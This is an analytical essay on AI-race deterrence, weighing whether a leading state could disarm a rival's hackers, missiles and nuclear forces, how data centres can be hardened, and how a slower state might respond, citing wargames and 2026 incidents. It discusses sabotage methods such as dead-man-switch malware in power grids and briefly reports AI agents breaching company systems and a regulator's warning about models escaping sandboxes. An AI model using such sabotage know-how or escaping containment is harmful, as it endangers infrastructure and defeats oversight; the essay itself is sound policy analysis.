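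### Why a few warheads may be enough

In his review for IAPS, Delaney suggested that dozens of warheads might survive a disarming attack. The slower state may need only a few of them for a high-altitude explosion, which he ranks as the state's most severe option.

When a nuclear weapon explodes above the atmosphere, gamma rays travel down into the air and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces an intense radio pulse that can damage electronics. A slower pulse then drives currents through long power lines and can overload transformers. The effects reach as far as the horizon, which is about 2,200 km away from a height of 400 km. One weapon above the middle of the United States could therefore affect most of the country, including data centres that the slower state had never located.

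The few real tests of nuclear explosions at high altitude took place before modern microchips existed. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific. It put out about 300 streetlights in Honolulu, some 1,400 km away, and the radiation it left in orbit later crippled several satellites. A Soviet test over Kazakhstan that October damaged a long telephone line and a buried power cable. The 1963 test ban ended such experiments.

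Delaney suggests that the damage would set AI back by years, but experts are divided on this. In 2019, the American power industry's research institute concluded that an attack would probably not black out the whole country, though it could black out a region of several states. Even then, losing power and some of its chips might delay a project for months, and the slower state could use several weapons if it had 30.

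So the leader has to be far more thorough with nuclear weapons than with hackers. In the earlier example, it could leave five hidden footholds and still prefer to attack, but if it left five warheads, its whole project would depend on the slower state being unwilling to use them.

### What would change these judgements

The most useful evidence about hackers would be how long they take to get back into the same network after losing access. Most published figures measure how quickly they rebuild relays, which is much easier. It would also help to know whether AI can find nearly all the intruders in a large network. Companies could test this by planting harmless footholds and counting how many the AI missed. If it found 99% of them, and the real intruders were no better hidden, the slower state would have to depend much more on insiders and weapons.

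For missiles, long hunts for launchers matter more than opening strikes. A campaign that kept mobile launchers from firing for months would show that the leading state could protect its whole dash to an AI breakout. Israel's campaign against Iran lasted only 12 days, and it did not stop Iran from firing missiles.

Fearon's case about nuclear forces would be weaker if a navy could follow every enemy submarine for months, or if interceptors regularly stopped warheads hidden among realistic decoys. It would be stronger if China kept more submarines at sea and more of its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, since the attack pimpale describes depends on hitting the submarines in port and the missiles in garrison.

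Much of this evidence would be secret. A navy that had learned to track submarines would not announce it, because the submarines would change their routes. A slower state that had lost its access to the leader's data centres would have good reason to pretend it still had it.

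## Can the leader put its projects out of reach in time?

A leader that can't find its rival's hackers and missiles can try to make them useless by hardening its own projects. This requires no attack on anyone, so it carries less risk of war. But the leader has to protect everything the projects need, from power lines to staff, and a leader that is only months ahead can't easily spend years doing it.

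### Burying a data centre

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. It gives no source or calculation for either figure, but 2026 prices allow a rough check.

The first gigawatt of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Suppose chips and other equipment make up three-quarters of this, and burial triples the cost of everything else. A buried gigawatt then costs $45 billion, and all five planned gigawatts cost $225 billion instead of $150 billion. The estimate looks about right for a site of that size. An 11-gigawatt site planned in Texas, which Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*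 lists among the coming "megacampuses", would cost about $500 billion to build underground.

These sums are now affordable. Haranas reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending this year. The biggest American technology companies together are spending about three times as much on computing clusters.

Finishing a buried site in time would be harder. The fastest planned gigawatt site is due to take 12 months to build, so a buried one might take three to five years, and its design could be out of date by then. Hendrycks and colleagues say that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If that continued, a project with today's largest budget would have only an eighth of the leading budget after three years. They add that expanding a buried site tenfold would be prohibitively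 difficult.

Existing underground data centres are tiny by comparison. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) calls them a specialised and expensive niche. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* reports that the cheapest one that a bunker company has priced would cost $45 million, including living quarters, and would open with a single floor of servers.

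Semafor points out that cool rock reduces the need for cooling equipment, but that helps only a small site. In eight months, a one-gigawatt data centre gives off enough heat to warm half a cubic kilometre of granite by about 20°C. The leader would have to carry nearly all of that heat to the surface through large pipes or shafts, which an enemy could attack without reaching the chips.

### Fordow

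Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, under an estimated 80 to 90 metres of rock. On June 22, 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 12 bombs on it, each weighing more than 13 tonnes and designed to explode deep underground. They aimed at two ventilation shafts, which Iran had capped with concrete a few days earlier. The first bomb at each shaft was meant to blow the cap off.

According to an early American intelligence assessment, the raids set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought the centrifuges at Fordow had stopped working because they are very sensitive to vibration. The bombers may therefore have disabled the plant without destroying the centrifuge hall.

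Chips tolerate shaking better than centrifuges do, but a buried data centre needs far more power and cooling than Fordow did. Damage that shut it down for a few months could ruin an eight-month dash, especially if the slower state could strike again before the leader finished repairs.

Fordow is a more worrying precedent for a Chinese leader than for an American one. No other country was known to have a bomb like the one the United States used there, or a stealth bomber able to carry it. To attack a buried American site without using nuclear weapons, China would probably have to target the site's power supply, software or staff.

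### Drones, missiles and air defences

Few AI projects are underground, and ordinary data centres have been attacked several times. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict (Fortune, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). An attack a month later damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. In July, Iran said it had hit two Amazon sites in Bahrain with missiles, and satellite images showed damage there (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*).

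The damage lasted much longer than early reports suggested. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that on March 3, Amazon said recovery in the Emirates was making progress. In mid-September, its Bahrain operation was still effectively offline, and it had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. A six-month outage at a leader's main site would take up most of an eight-month dash.

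Amazon had spread its equipment over several sites so that one could take over if another failed. But Chan notes that the sites in each region are all within 100 kilometres of one another, and some customers lost data permanently when Iran hit more than one. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* treats this as a limit of keeping backups within a region. An AI developer can avoid losing its model this way by storing copies far away, although each copy gives thieves another target and the developer can't back up its chips.

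Some protection is cheap. Fattah and colleagues cite an estimate that perimeter walls and server shielding add 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre, or at most about $2 billion for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. The estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels. Such measures might stop fragments or a small drone, but not a large missile.

The Emirati government is also considering interceptors and jamming equipment for its new sites. The country's air defences shot down Iranian ballistic missiles during the war, but Marks asks in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* whether that protection covers data centres or excludes them as commercial property. Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles.

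Air defences would slow AI research very little, because soldiers would operate them and the data centre could keep running while they were installed. Their main limit is the supply of interceptors. Air defences also don't protect against hackers or insiders, and a short-range drone launched from a nearby warehouse might leave them little time to react.

### Spreading a project out and hiding it

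A dispersed project has no single site that a missile can destroy. But chips training the same model normally have to communicate constantly. Each group of chips uses its own share of the data to calculate adjustments to the model, and all the groups then combine their adjustments before the next step. Slow links between distant sites would leave expensive chips waiting.

Developers can reduce this problem by having the sites communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The groups communicated 500 times less than usual and produced models that were about as good, though small. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that such methods, along with better chips and algorithms, will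 eventually let developers advance the frontier without big data centres.

Suppose the leader spreads an eight-month dash over 12 equal sites, and the slower state destroys six of them after two months. The remaining six months of work now take a year, so the dash takes 14 months instead of eight. If the whole project had been at one site, a single successful attack could have ended it. Dispersal lets the project survive the attack, but the slower state can use the delay to attack again.

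The slower state would also have to start a larger conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues place attacks on many data centres at the top of their escalation ladder, above a strike on one. A state willing to bomb one remote site might not be willing to bomb 12.

Spreading the work across 12 sites would hinder hackers less than other attackers, because the sites would probably run the same software. One flaw could let hackers into all 12, and the cables between the sites would be extra targets. The leader would also need guards and air defences at every site, so it might protect each one less well.

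Large sites are hard to hide. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight," with a map that claimed to show where the Abu Dhabi campus was being built. The location wasn't public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters.

A leader might have more success hiding which of its known sites was running the dash. If 12 looked alike and the slower state could destroy only three, it would have a one in four chance of hitting the right one. This would barely slow the leader, but it would work only if staff and their messages didn't give the site away. Hiding the site could also lead to a pointless war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a state might fire missiles at a data centre in the false belief that its rival's most advanced AI was there.

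### Security against state hackers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Level | What it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
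| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations |
| 5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

The leading AI companies are well short of level 5. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most were moving from level 2 to level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts them at roughly level 3. Anthropic has adopted a few stronger measures, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. But in April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its restricted release began.

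In October, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that the intrusion did not reach model weights, source code or conversations and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

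The intrusion is better evidence about spying than about sabotage, since business systems don't train models. It is still worrying that a startup could get so far, since a government would have more people, more money and less concern for the rules.

The RAND levels also measure protection against theft, but a leader planning a dash needs protection against sabotage. At ten megabits a second, stealing two terabytes of weights would take more than 18 days, so a limit on outgoing data gives defenders time to notice. That limit wouldn't slow a command to delete the weights, which would take a fraction of a second. Some security measures help against both theft and sabotage, but a project could reach level 5 and still stop if someone cut off its electricity.

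Theft also matters because it could let the slower state catch up. A separate RAND report finds that algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and documents.

Level 5 will take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first set of requirements for it, with 43 controls, and aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, since developers have to plan these long in advance. Some companies may not be aiming that high. According to *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, Google DeepMind's policy recommends about level 4 for AI that can do AI research with hardly any human involvement. A rival would have most reason to attack at that point.

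A leader could protect part of its project sooner. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), developers can already build level 5 sites for running trained models. These sites rely on devices that let data travel in only one direction and on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. Operators have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted access.

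Software that can't be changed would be a serious handicap in a dash, because AI systems that design their successors have to change code and test new models constantly. The leader might keep its AI researchers in a secure site and train the new models somewhere more flexible, but hackers could then attack the training.

### Can AI find the flaws first?

AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws, which could leave hackers with fewer to exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to KrebsOnSecurity, more than in any full year before 2026.

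Yet the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds, the number they exploit has roughly doubled as well. Many flaws also remain unfixed after they are found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

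Delay has become more dangerous. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. Hackers could therefore exploit a listed but unfixed flaw almost as soon as they learn about it.

A leader has an easier task than the world as a whole, because it only has to fix the software its own project uses. It could also apply its best AI to that software before anyone else had access to the model. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a project with enough AIs fixing bugs might withstand even a top-priority operation by a rival state.

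But the leader might have to find nearly every vulnerability. Suppose the slower state has ten secret exploits, any one of which could stop the project, and the leader has an independent chance of finding and fixing each.

| Chance of fixing each exploit | Chance of fixing all ten |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Many exploits would cause only a short delay. *Against racing to AGI* notes that hackers have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even during wars involving states with strong cyber forces. A leader with good backups could probably tolerate a few flaws it had missed. Judging by present figures, AI seems to have shortened the useful life of individual exploits, but it has not yet disarmed hackers, who can use AI to find replacements.

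### Staff, chips and electricity

An insider can get past many of these defences. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that someone with access to an AI data centre could damage network equipment or sabotage hardware and software. In a survey it cites, 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40% in 2024.

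Background checks and a rule that two people must approve any important change would make sabotage harder but would also slow the work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large share of the top researchers in an American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals. If stricter vetting removed a fifth of the researchers and progress slowed in proportion, work that would have taken eight months would take ten. Once AI did most of the research, the loss would be smaller and fewer people would need access. But anyone who could still alter the AIs doing the research might do more damage than a disloyal human researcher could today.

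*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built with parts from existing suppliers could contain components that China had planted for spying or sabotage. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, and most advanced chips still come from Taiwan. A leader that already has enough chips can ignore a blockade during a short dash to breakout, but it can't as easily remove a hidden fault from chips it has already installed.

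Other equipment is hard to replace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) points to the transformers, copper cables and fibre optics on which data centres depend. A leader could stockpile spares at modest cost if manufacturers had them available.

Electricity is harder. Running a one-gigawatt site on diesel generators for eight months would take about 1.5 billion litres of fuel, more than four supertankers can carry. The leader would need its own power station instead. Developers of a proposed site in Utah plan to build a nine-gigawatt station with a dedicated gas pipeline, according to the Modern War Institute. Such a station would protect the site from a failure of the public grid, but a saboteur could attack the pipeline.

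### The dilemma of timing

Hardening is slow and visible, so it may provoke the sabotage it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even rumours of it could cause alarm. The risk depends on which protections the leader chooses. Some of the times in the table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Time needed | What a rival might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Burying a gigawatt site | Three to five years | Excavation, almost from the start |
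| Moving chip production home | Years | New factories |
| Reaching security level 5 | Until 2028 or 2029 | Its hackers gradually losing access |
| Installing air defences | Months, if interceptors are available | Radars and launchers |
| Dispersing training over existing sites | Probably months | New cables, and perhaps little else |

Suppose the slower state has a 20% chance of deciding to sabotage a buried site in each year of construction. The chance that it does so at some point is about 49% over three years and 67% over five. Building the same site above ground in one year would cut the chance during construction to 20%, but the site would still be exposed afterwards.

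Fordow is evidence against assuming that a bunker will provoke an early attack. The American, British and French governments revealed its existence in September 2009, while Iran was still building it, and nobody bombed it for nearly 16 years. But an enrichment plant was only one step toward a bomb, and Iran could not have used a bomb to dominate the United States. A state that expected a rival's buried data centre to produce superintelligence would have much less reason to wait. The delay didn't save Fordow, because American analysts spent years studying the plant and working out how to hit it.

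The Emirati plan shows how a government can harden data centres even when it isn't planning a dash. After the Iranian attacks, officials began revising their plans for the five-gigawatt campus. According to Reuters' sources, it will probably become a network of sites across the country, and officials are considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and construction times. The first gigawatt is going ahead on its original site with some extra protection, so the project can continue while the government plans something safer.

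A leader could keep developing AI in ordinary data centres, begin with quiet improvements such as better software security, and build bunkers for only the last stage of the dash. This would preserve more of its lead than waiting for the bunkers, but it would have to pay for both the data centres and the bunkers, and its current projects would remain exposed to sabotage. The slower state would also face a deadline, because shortly before the bunkers opened it could still do serious damage but would know it was about to lose the chance.

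## How would the slower state respond?

A disarming attack sets a deadline for the slower state, as the opening of a bunker does, but the slower state can foresee when the bunker will open and has to guess when the attack will come. If it expects to lose its hackers or missiles, it has a reason to use them while they still work, even if it would rather wait. Nuclear strategists call this pressure "use it or lose it".

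Besides sabotaging its rival early, the slower state could let local units act without orders, hide its forces better, set up its access for sabotage years in advance, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

### Now or later

Suppose the slower state has seen worrying signs at the leader's main AI project. Sabotage now has a 60% chance of stopping it. In a few months the state will know more about which site matters, and the project will have less time to recover, so the chance will rise to 80%. But if the leader disarms the state in the meantime, it will fall to 30%. If p is the chance that the leader does so, waiting gives an overall chance of

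*0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.8 − 0.5p*

This is better than 60% only while p is below 40%. The state can therefore think that the leader will probably leave it alone and still have better odds with immediate sabotage. The example leaves out the harm that needless sabotage could do. Sabotaging a harmless project could start a war, so a real government would probably wait at somewhat higher levels of risk.

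The threshold moves when the other numbers change:

| Situation | Sabotage now | Later, if not disarmed | Later, if disarmed | Waiting is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| The slower state hides its forces better | 60% | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| Most of its forces can survive and act | 60% | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| The leader is hardening its project | 60% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
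| Routine patching is closing off access | 60% | 60% | 30% | Never |

In the last row, the slower state has a reason to sabotage now even if the leader never attacks. If waiting no longer improves the odds that sabotage will work, any risk of a disarming attack makes acting now look better.

The leader can make the same calculation. If it thinks the slower state's fears are close to the threshold, it has more reason to disarm that state quickly, which raises p further. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, with sabotage in place of nuclear weapons.

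### Acting early

A state that fears a disarming attack is under pressure to skip small acts of sabotage and do as much damage as it can in one attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if all other communication fails, an early escalation can itself show the leader that it has crossed a line. But each such warning may reveal a way into the leader's networks and prompt a search for the rest. Suppose the state has ten footholds in those networks and loses two with each warning. After three warnings it has four left, and the leader is on alert. A single large attack, however, takes away the leader's chance to back down.

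Early sabotage might not achieve much, because developers can often restore a model from an earlier copy. A state that uses up its best access to a rival's systems on a one-month delay could end up worse off than if it had waited. Early sabotage makes the most sense if the slower state can use the delay, for example to catch up or to make its remaining forces harder to find.

Even a successful disarming attack might lead the slower state to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. The same hackers do much of the sabotage and the theft, so an attack on them could remove both hopes.

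### Delegating and automating

The leader might try to cut the links between the slower state's government and its forces. The slower state could prepare by authorising local commanders to act if they lose contact. Nuclear powers have made similar arrangements. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and British missile submarines carry sealed letters containing the prime minister's orders in case an attack destroys the government.

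The state could also automate the decision. Its hackers might leave a program inside a power company's network and set it to cause damage if it stops receiving a regular message. Cutting off the hackers would then trigger the sabotage. If the leading state knew about such programs, it would expect to gain much less from a disarming attack, but the slower state would have to reveal that they existed without revealing where they were.

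The messages could also stop for innocent reasons, such as a technician on the leader's side replacing a router, and this could start a conflict that neither government had chosen. If the state had 20 of these programs, each with an independent 1% chance per year of going off by mistake, the chance of at least one accident in any given year would be 18%.

A nuclear wargame with 580 players in 115 teams gives some evidence on delegation. The organisers varied only whether a team had secret access to its opponent's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems had a weakness. Teams with a weakness were most dangerous when they were confident rather than afraid. Some thought they could manage the problem by delegating or automating launch authority, which raised the risk of an accidental or unintended launch. Overconfident teams with access to the other side's systems behaved most riskily,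 as they were more inclined to attack nuclear forces and put their own on alert. The leader would have similar access before a disarming attack, so its confidence may be a bigger danger than the slower state's fear.

A state might go further and let AI choose its moves. *AI as Strategist* reports anecdotal evidence from experiments with a few models. The experiments suggest that AI agents could exchange dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation can be drawn into an escalating spiral. The slower state might still use AI this way to decide faster. In the earlier hypothetical case, it needed a month to decide how to respond to a dash. Cutting that to a day would give its surviving forces almost another month to act, but would leave people very little time to notice that an alarm was false.

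### Making the means harder to remove

Spreading out and hiding its means of sabotage looks like the slower state's safest response. It could divide its hackers among agencies that use separate equipment, keep spare command links, and move its missiles regularly. These steps would help more of its capability survive an attack by the leader without making its own first strike more effective. In the example, raising the chance of successful sabotage after a disarming attack from 30% to 50% lets the state wait calmly at a much higher level of risk.

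The slower state has to start moving its missiles before a crisis, because weekly movements attract little attention, while sending every missile out of its base on the same night looks like preparation for an attack. The leader also has to know roughly what the slower state has done. Otherwise it may wrongly believe it can find everything, and attack a force it can't disarm.

Setting up access in advance has more mixed effects, but states will probably do it anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja think that intelligence agencies and cyber forces need little reason to spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. Ferren and colleagues say that China has built its hacking apparatus for leverage in peacetime and disruption in war.

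The slower state is most likely to feel pressure to use its access before losing it when that access depends on live control from home, since the leader can cut the connection or fix the vulnerability at any time. A dormant program or a recruited technician could still act after the leader cut the connection, so the slower state would have less reason to hurry. But if the leader found such a program, it would have trouble believing the program was there only for spying.

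Finding this sort of access in peacetime has not led to war. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) treats the May 2023 American warning about the Volt Typhoon hackers as the point when the Chinese cyber threat matured. The United States stopped at exposure and takedowns, but it might respond less patiently if it found the same hackers during a dash.

### Threatening something other than AI

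The slower state could warn that if it loses its means of sabotage, it will attack power grids, ports or banks. A large country has thousands of such targets and can't protect them all as well as it could protect a dozen AI sites. But the threat deters only if the forces needed to carry it out would survive the leading state's attack.

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need threats like this, because delaying an AI project is a weak penalty when the prize may be world dominance. He also thinks they make deterrence more dangerous. States often consider denial less escalatory than punishment, and attacks on a country's wider economy could lead to general war.

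Hendrycks and Khoja mention that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They offer this as an example of a vague threat that works, since nobody has taken down the American grid with a cyberattack. China would therefore risk a nuclear response by carrying out its own threat. That threat would be more believable if China's government thought it had already lost nearly everything, as it might after a disarming attack.

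The responses differ most in how they work during a crisis. Dispersal reduces the leader's reward for attacking and does not require the slower state to act sooner. Dormant access and threats to other assets can also reduce the reward, but a mistake with either could do great harm. Early sabotage does little to discourage a disarming attack unless the leader sees the danger in time to hold back.

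### Misreading the leader

All of this assumes that the slower state can tell when a disarming attack is coming. Many of the signs have innocent explanations. Companies patch their software, governments remove foreign hackers, satellites break down, and spies probe military networks every day.

Suppose the slower state starts with a 10% estimate that the leader is about to disarm it. It then loses access to several AI companies, power firms and phone networks in one week. If such losses had an 80% chance of happening before a disarming attack and a 5% chance otherwise, the estimate should rise to 64%. That is above the 40% threshold, so the state would prefer immediate sabotage, even though there would still be a 36% chance that the leader was not about to disarm it.

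AI is making large rounds of patching more common. If the slower state had a 20% chance of losing that much access in an ordinary week, its estimate would rise only to about 31%, and it would wait. Frequent patching could therefore reduce false alarms once the state had got used to it, but it would also make a real disarming attack harder to distinguish from patching.

AI progress is also hard to track. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay gives four reasons. Governments watch chips, computing power and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data. Progress can outpace the agencies trying to follow it. The work is spread over many companies and sites, including at least a dozen American labs that develop frontier models. And the spying needed to follow it is provocative, because access that lets a state monitor a project may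 also let it steal the results.

His example of a surprise is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had not expected it. R1 needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, so a government that had counted only data centres would have missed it.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a push toward superintelligence, or might miss a powerful new kind of model until it was too late. Since a missed breakthrough could be irreversible, each side would be tempted to act on weak evidence, and each would know the other was tempted too. Mazarr also doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

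Arnold thinks China currently has the easier task, because American labs have lax security and operate in an open society. A disarming attack would reduce that advantage. Hackers who could sabotage a project can often also see what is happening inside it, so the slower state would lose some of its best information when it had most reason to fear a breakout.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think that without cooperative measures, rational states would inevitably escalate, and that inspections, talks about red lines and graduated responses would make mistakes less likely.

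They are largely right about AI projects, since two states that had never heard of MAIM could still misjudge each other's progress. Their remedies help less when the slower state is interpreting the leader's cyber operations. An inspector in a data centre might confirm that it wasn't running automated AI research, but couldn't rule out an attack on the slower state's hackers the next day. The leader could announce large security sweeps in advance to avoid alarming anyone, but the hackers would use the notice to entrench themselves elsewhere.

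AI can also create false warnings. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes an incident, reported by CNN, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. Boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war, but a state would have much less time to check a false report of an imminent disarming attack.

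### What people do in exercises

No government has faced this decision, so exercises are the nearest thing to direct evidence. RAND runs a series called Day After AGI. Rich Girven writes that staging plausible crises brings structured feedback to a still largely speculative area of policy.

Players play the president's senior security advisers, according to RAND. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the meeting, staff present courses of action, and the group recommends one to the president.

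Two Moonshots, the scenario about China's $200 billion AGI programme, puts Americans in something like the slower state's position. In its second turn, a leading American company asks for government support after passing a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI. Across six runs, players disagreed about whether to believe these technical claims and what China would gain by reaching AGI first.

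Players who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended aggressive responses that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They also took more seriously the options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Recommendations also depended on how much time players thought they had.

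This fits the early-sabotage example, in which a state has the strongest reason to act when it expects to lose its chance soon. But no rival had attacked the players' means of sabotage, and the American company's announcement suggested that the players' country might not be behind.

RAND also has a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Sunnylands (2026) held a retreat with RAND in May that included an exercise on that theme. The participants were senior officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff from both parties, researchers and leaders of several AI labs, the kind of people who might advise a president in a real crisis. However, the retreat was about securing American leadership in AI, so it is more useful for studying how the leading state thinks than how a slower state would respond.

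CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a tabletop exercise with members of Congress in which an AI agent played China. The agent began by disrupting the contractors that move supplies for the American military. The American side tried to defend a wide range of targets, and by the third move the agent had turned to logistics software that nobody was defending. It left the systems running but corrupted the data that planners used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. It also targeted training data, suppliers' connections and the digital keys that let programs communicate.

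A slower state that could no longer get into a data centre might adapt in the same way and attack a supplier. The exercise shows that this tactic is plausible, but it provides little evidence about how often it would work against a well-defended AI project or whether a Chinese government would choose it.

In Abecassis's wargames, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, mutual sabotage similarly slowed both countries' AI projects without stopping them. He had not yet seen a game in which even unrestricted cyberwarfare or physical strikes could halt AI development. He calls this dynamic stable, in that the sabotage continued without ending the race.

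If real sabotage worked like this, the slower state would have less reason to panic about losing one method, and the leader would have less reason to remove it. But his sample is small, and the results of tabletop games depend heavily on what the organisers or umpires believe. For example, an umpire who thinks developers can recover from sabotage in a month will let them do so in the game.

The exercises have other weaknesses as evidence. Most of the players whose choices were reported were American, and officials in Beijing may weigh the same risks differently. The players' involvement ended once they had given their advice, whereas a real government could argue for weeks, under far more pressure. RAND's reports summarise discussions and recommendations, which help show what people think matters but can't establish how likely an attack is. None of the exercises tested the full sequence of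 a disarming attack followed by a dash.

### What Beijing appears to believe

A Chinese government that didn't expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to sabotage an American project early. According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

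Public Chinese statements in 2026 show concern about AI, but not clearly about a rival disarming China's means of sabotage before a breakout. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Around the same time, the country's internet regulator warned about a danger that China and the United States share, that of advanced models escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them.

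An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that no major power wants to fall behind, but that AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous weapons could cause instability that spreads across borders. It recommends making AI safety an important topic at high-level meetings with the United States, and presents China as open to such talks.

The two governments had an opportunity in September, when Xi Jinping visited the White House. The Atlantic Council noted beforehand, in *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. In November, Lonergan was still asking whether the two countries could build confidence in each other over AI, in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

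China's AI industry doesn't seem to be organised around a race to superintelligence either. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that government priorities and constraints on the industry have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. This fits the view that many Chinese experts see AI as a gradual contest. It could also mean that China is making do with too few chips and would join a race to superintelligence if it could.

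Governments' behaviour may be better evidence of how they would respond than their speeches are. Abecassis asks why neither country has yet gone beyond export controls and openly threatened or sabotaged the other's AI projects. The simplest answer is that neither government thinks a decisive breakthrough is close enough to justify the risk. But successful covert sabotage might never become public. Hendrycks and Khoja also assume that Chinese security analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do.

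If Beijing worries more about American cyberattacks than about American superintelligence, it may react quickly to the loss of its networks even if it is slow to recognise a dash for superintelligence. It would also have good reasons to disperse its cyber forces and protect its command links now, and doing so would make a disarming attack less attractive. The situation would be more dangerous if Chinese leaders became convinced of the threat only when a breakout seemed months away. Dispersing forces and building new command links can take years, so they might instead order sabotage or delegate authority, which a government can do in a day.
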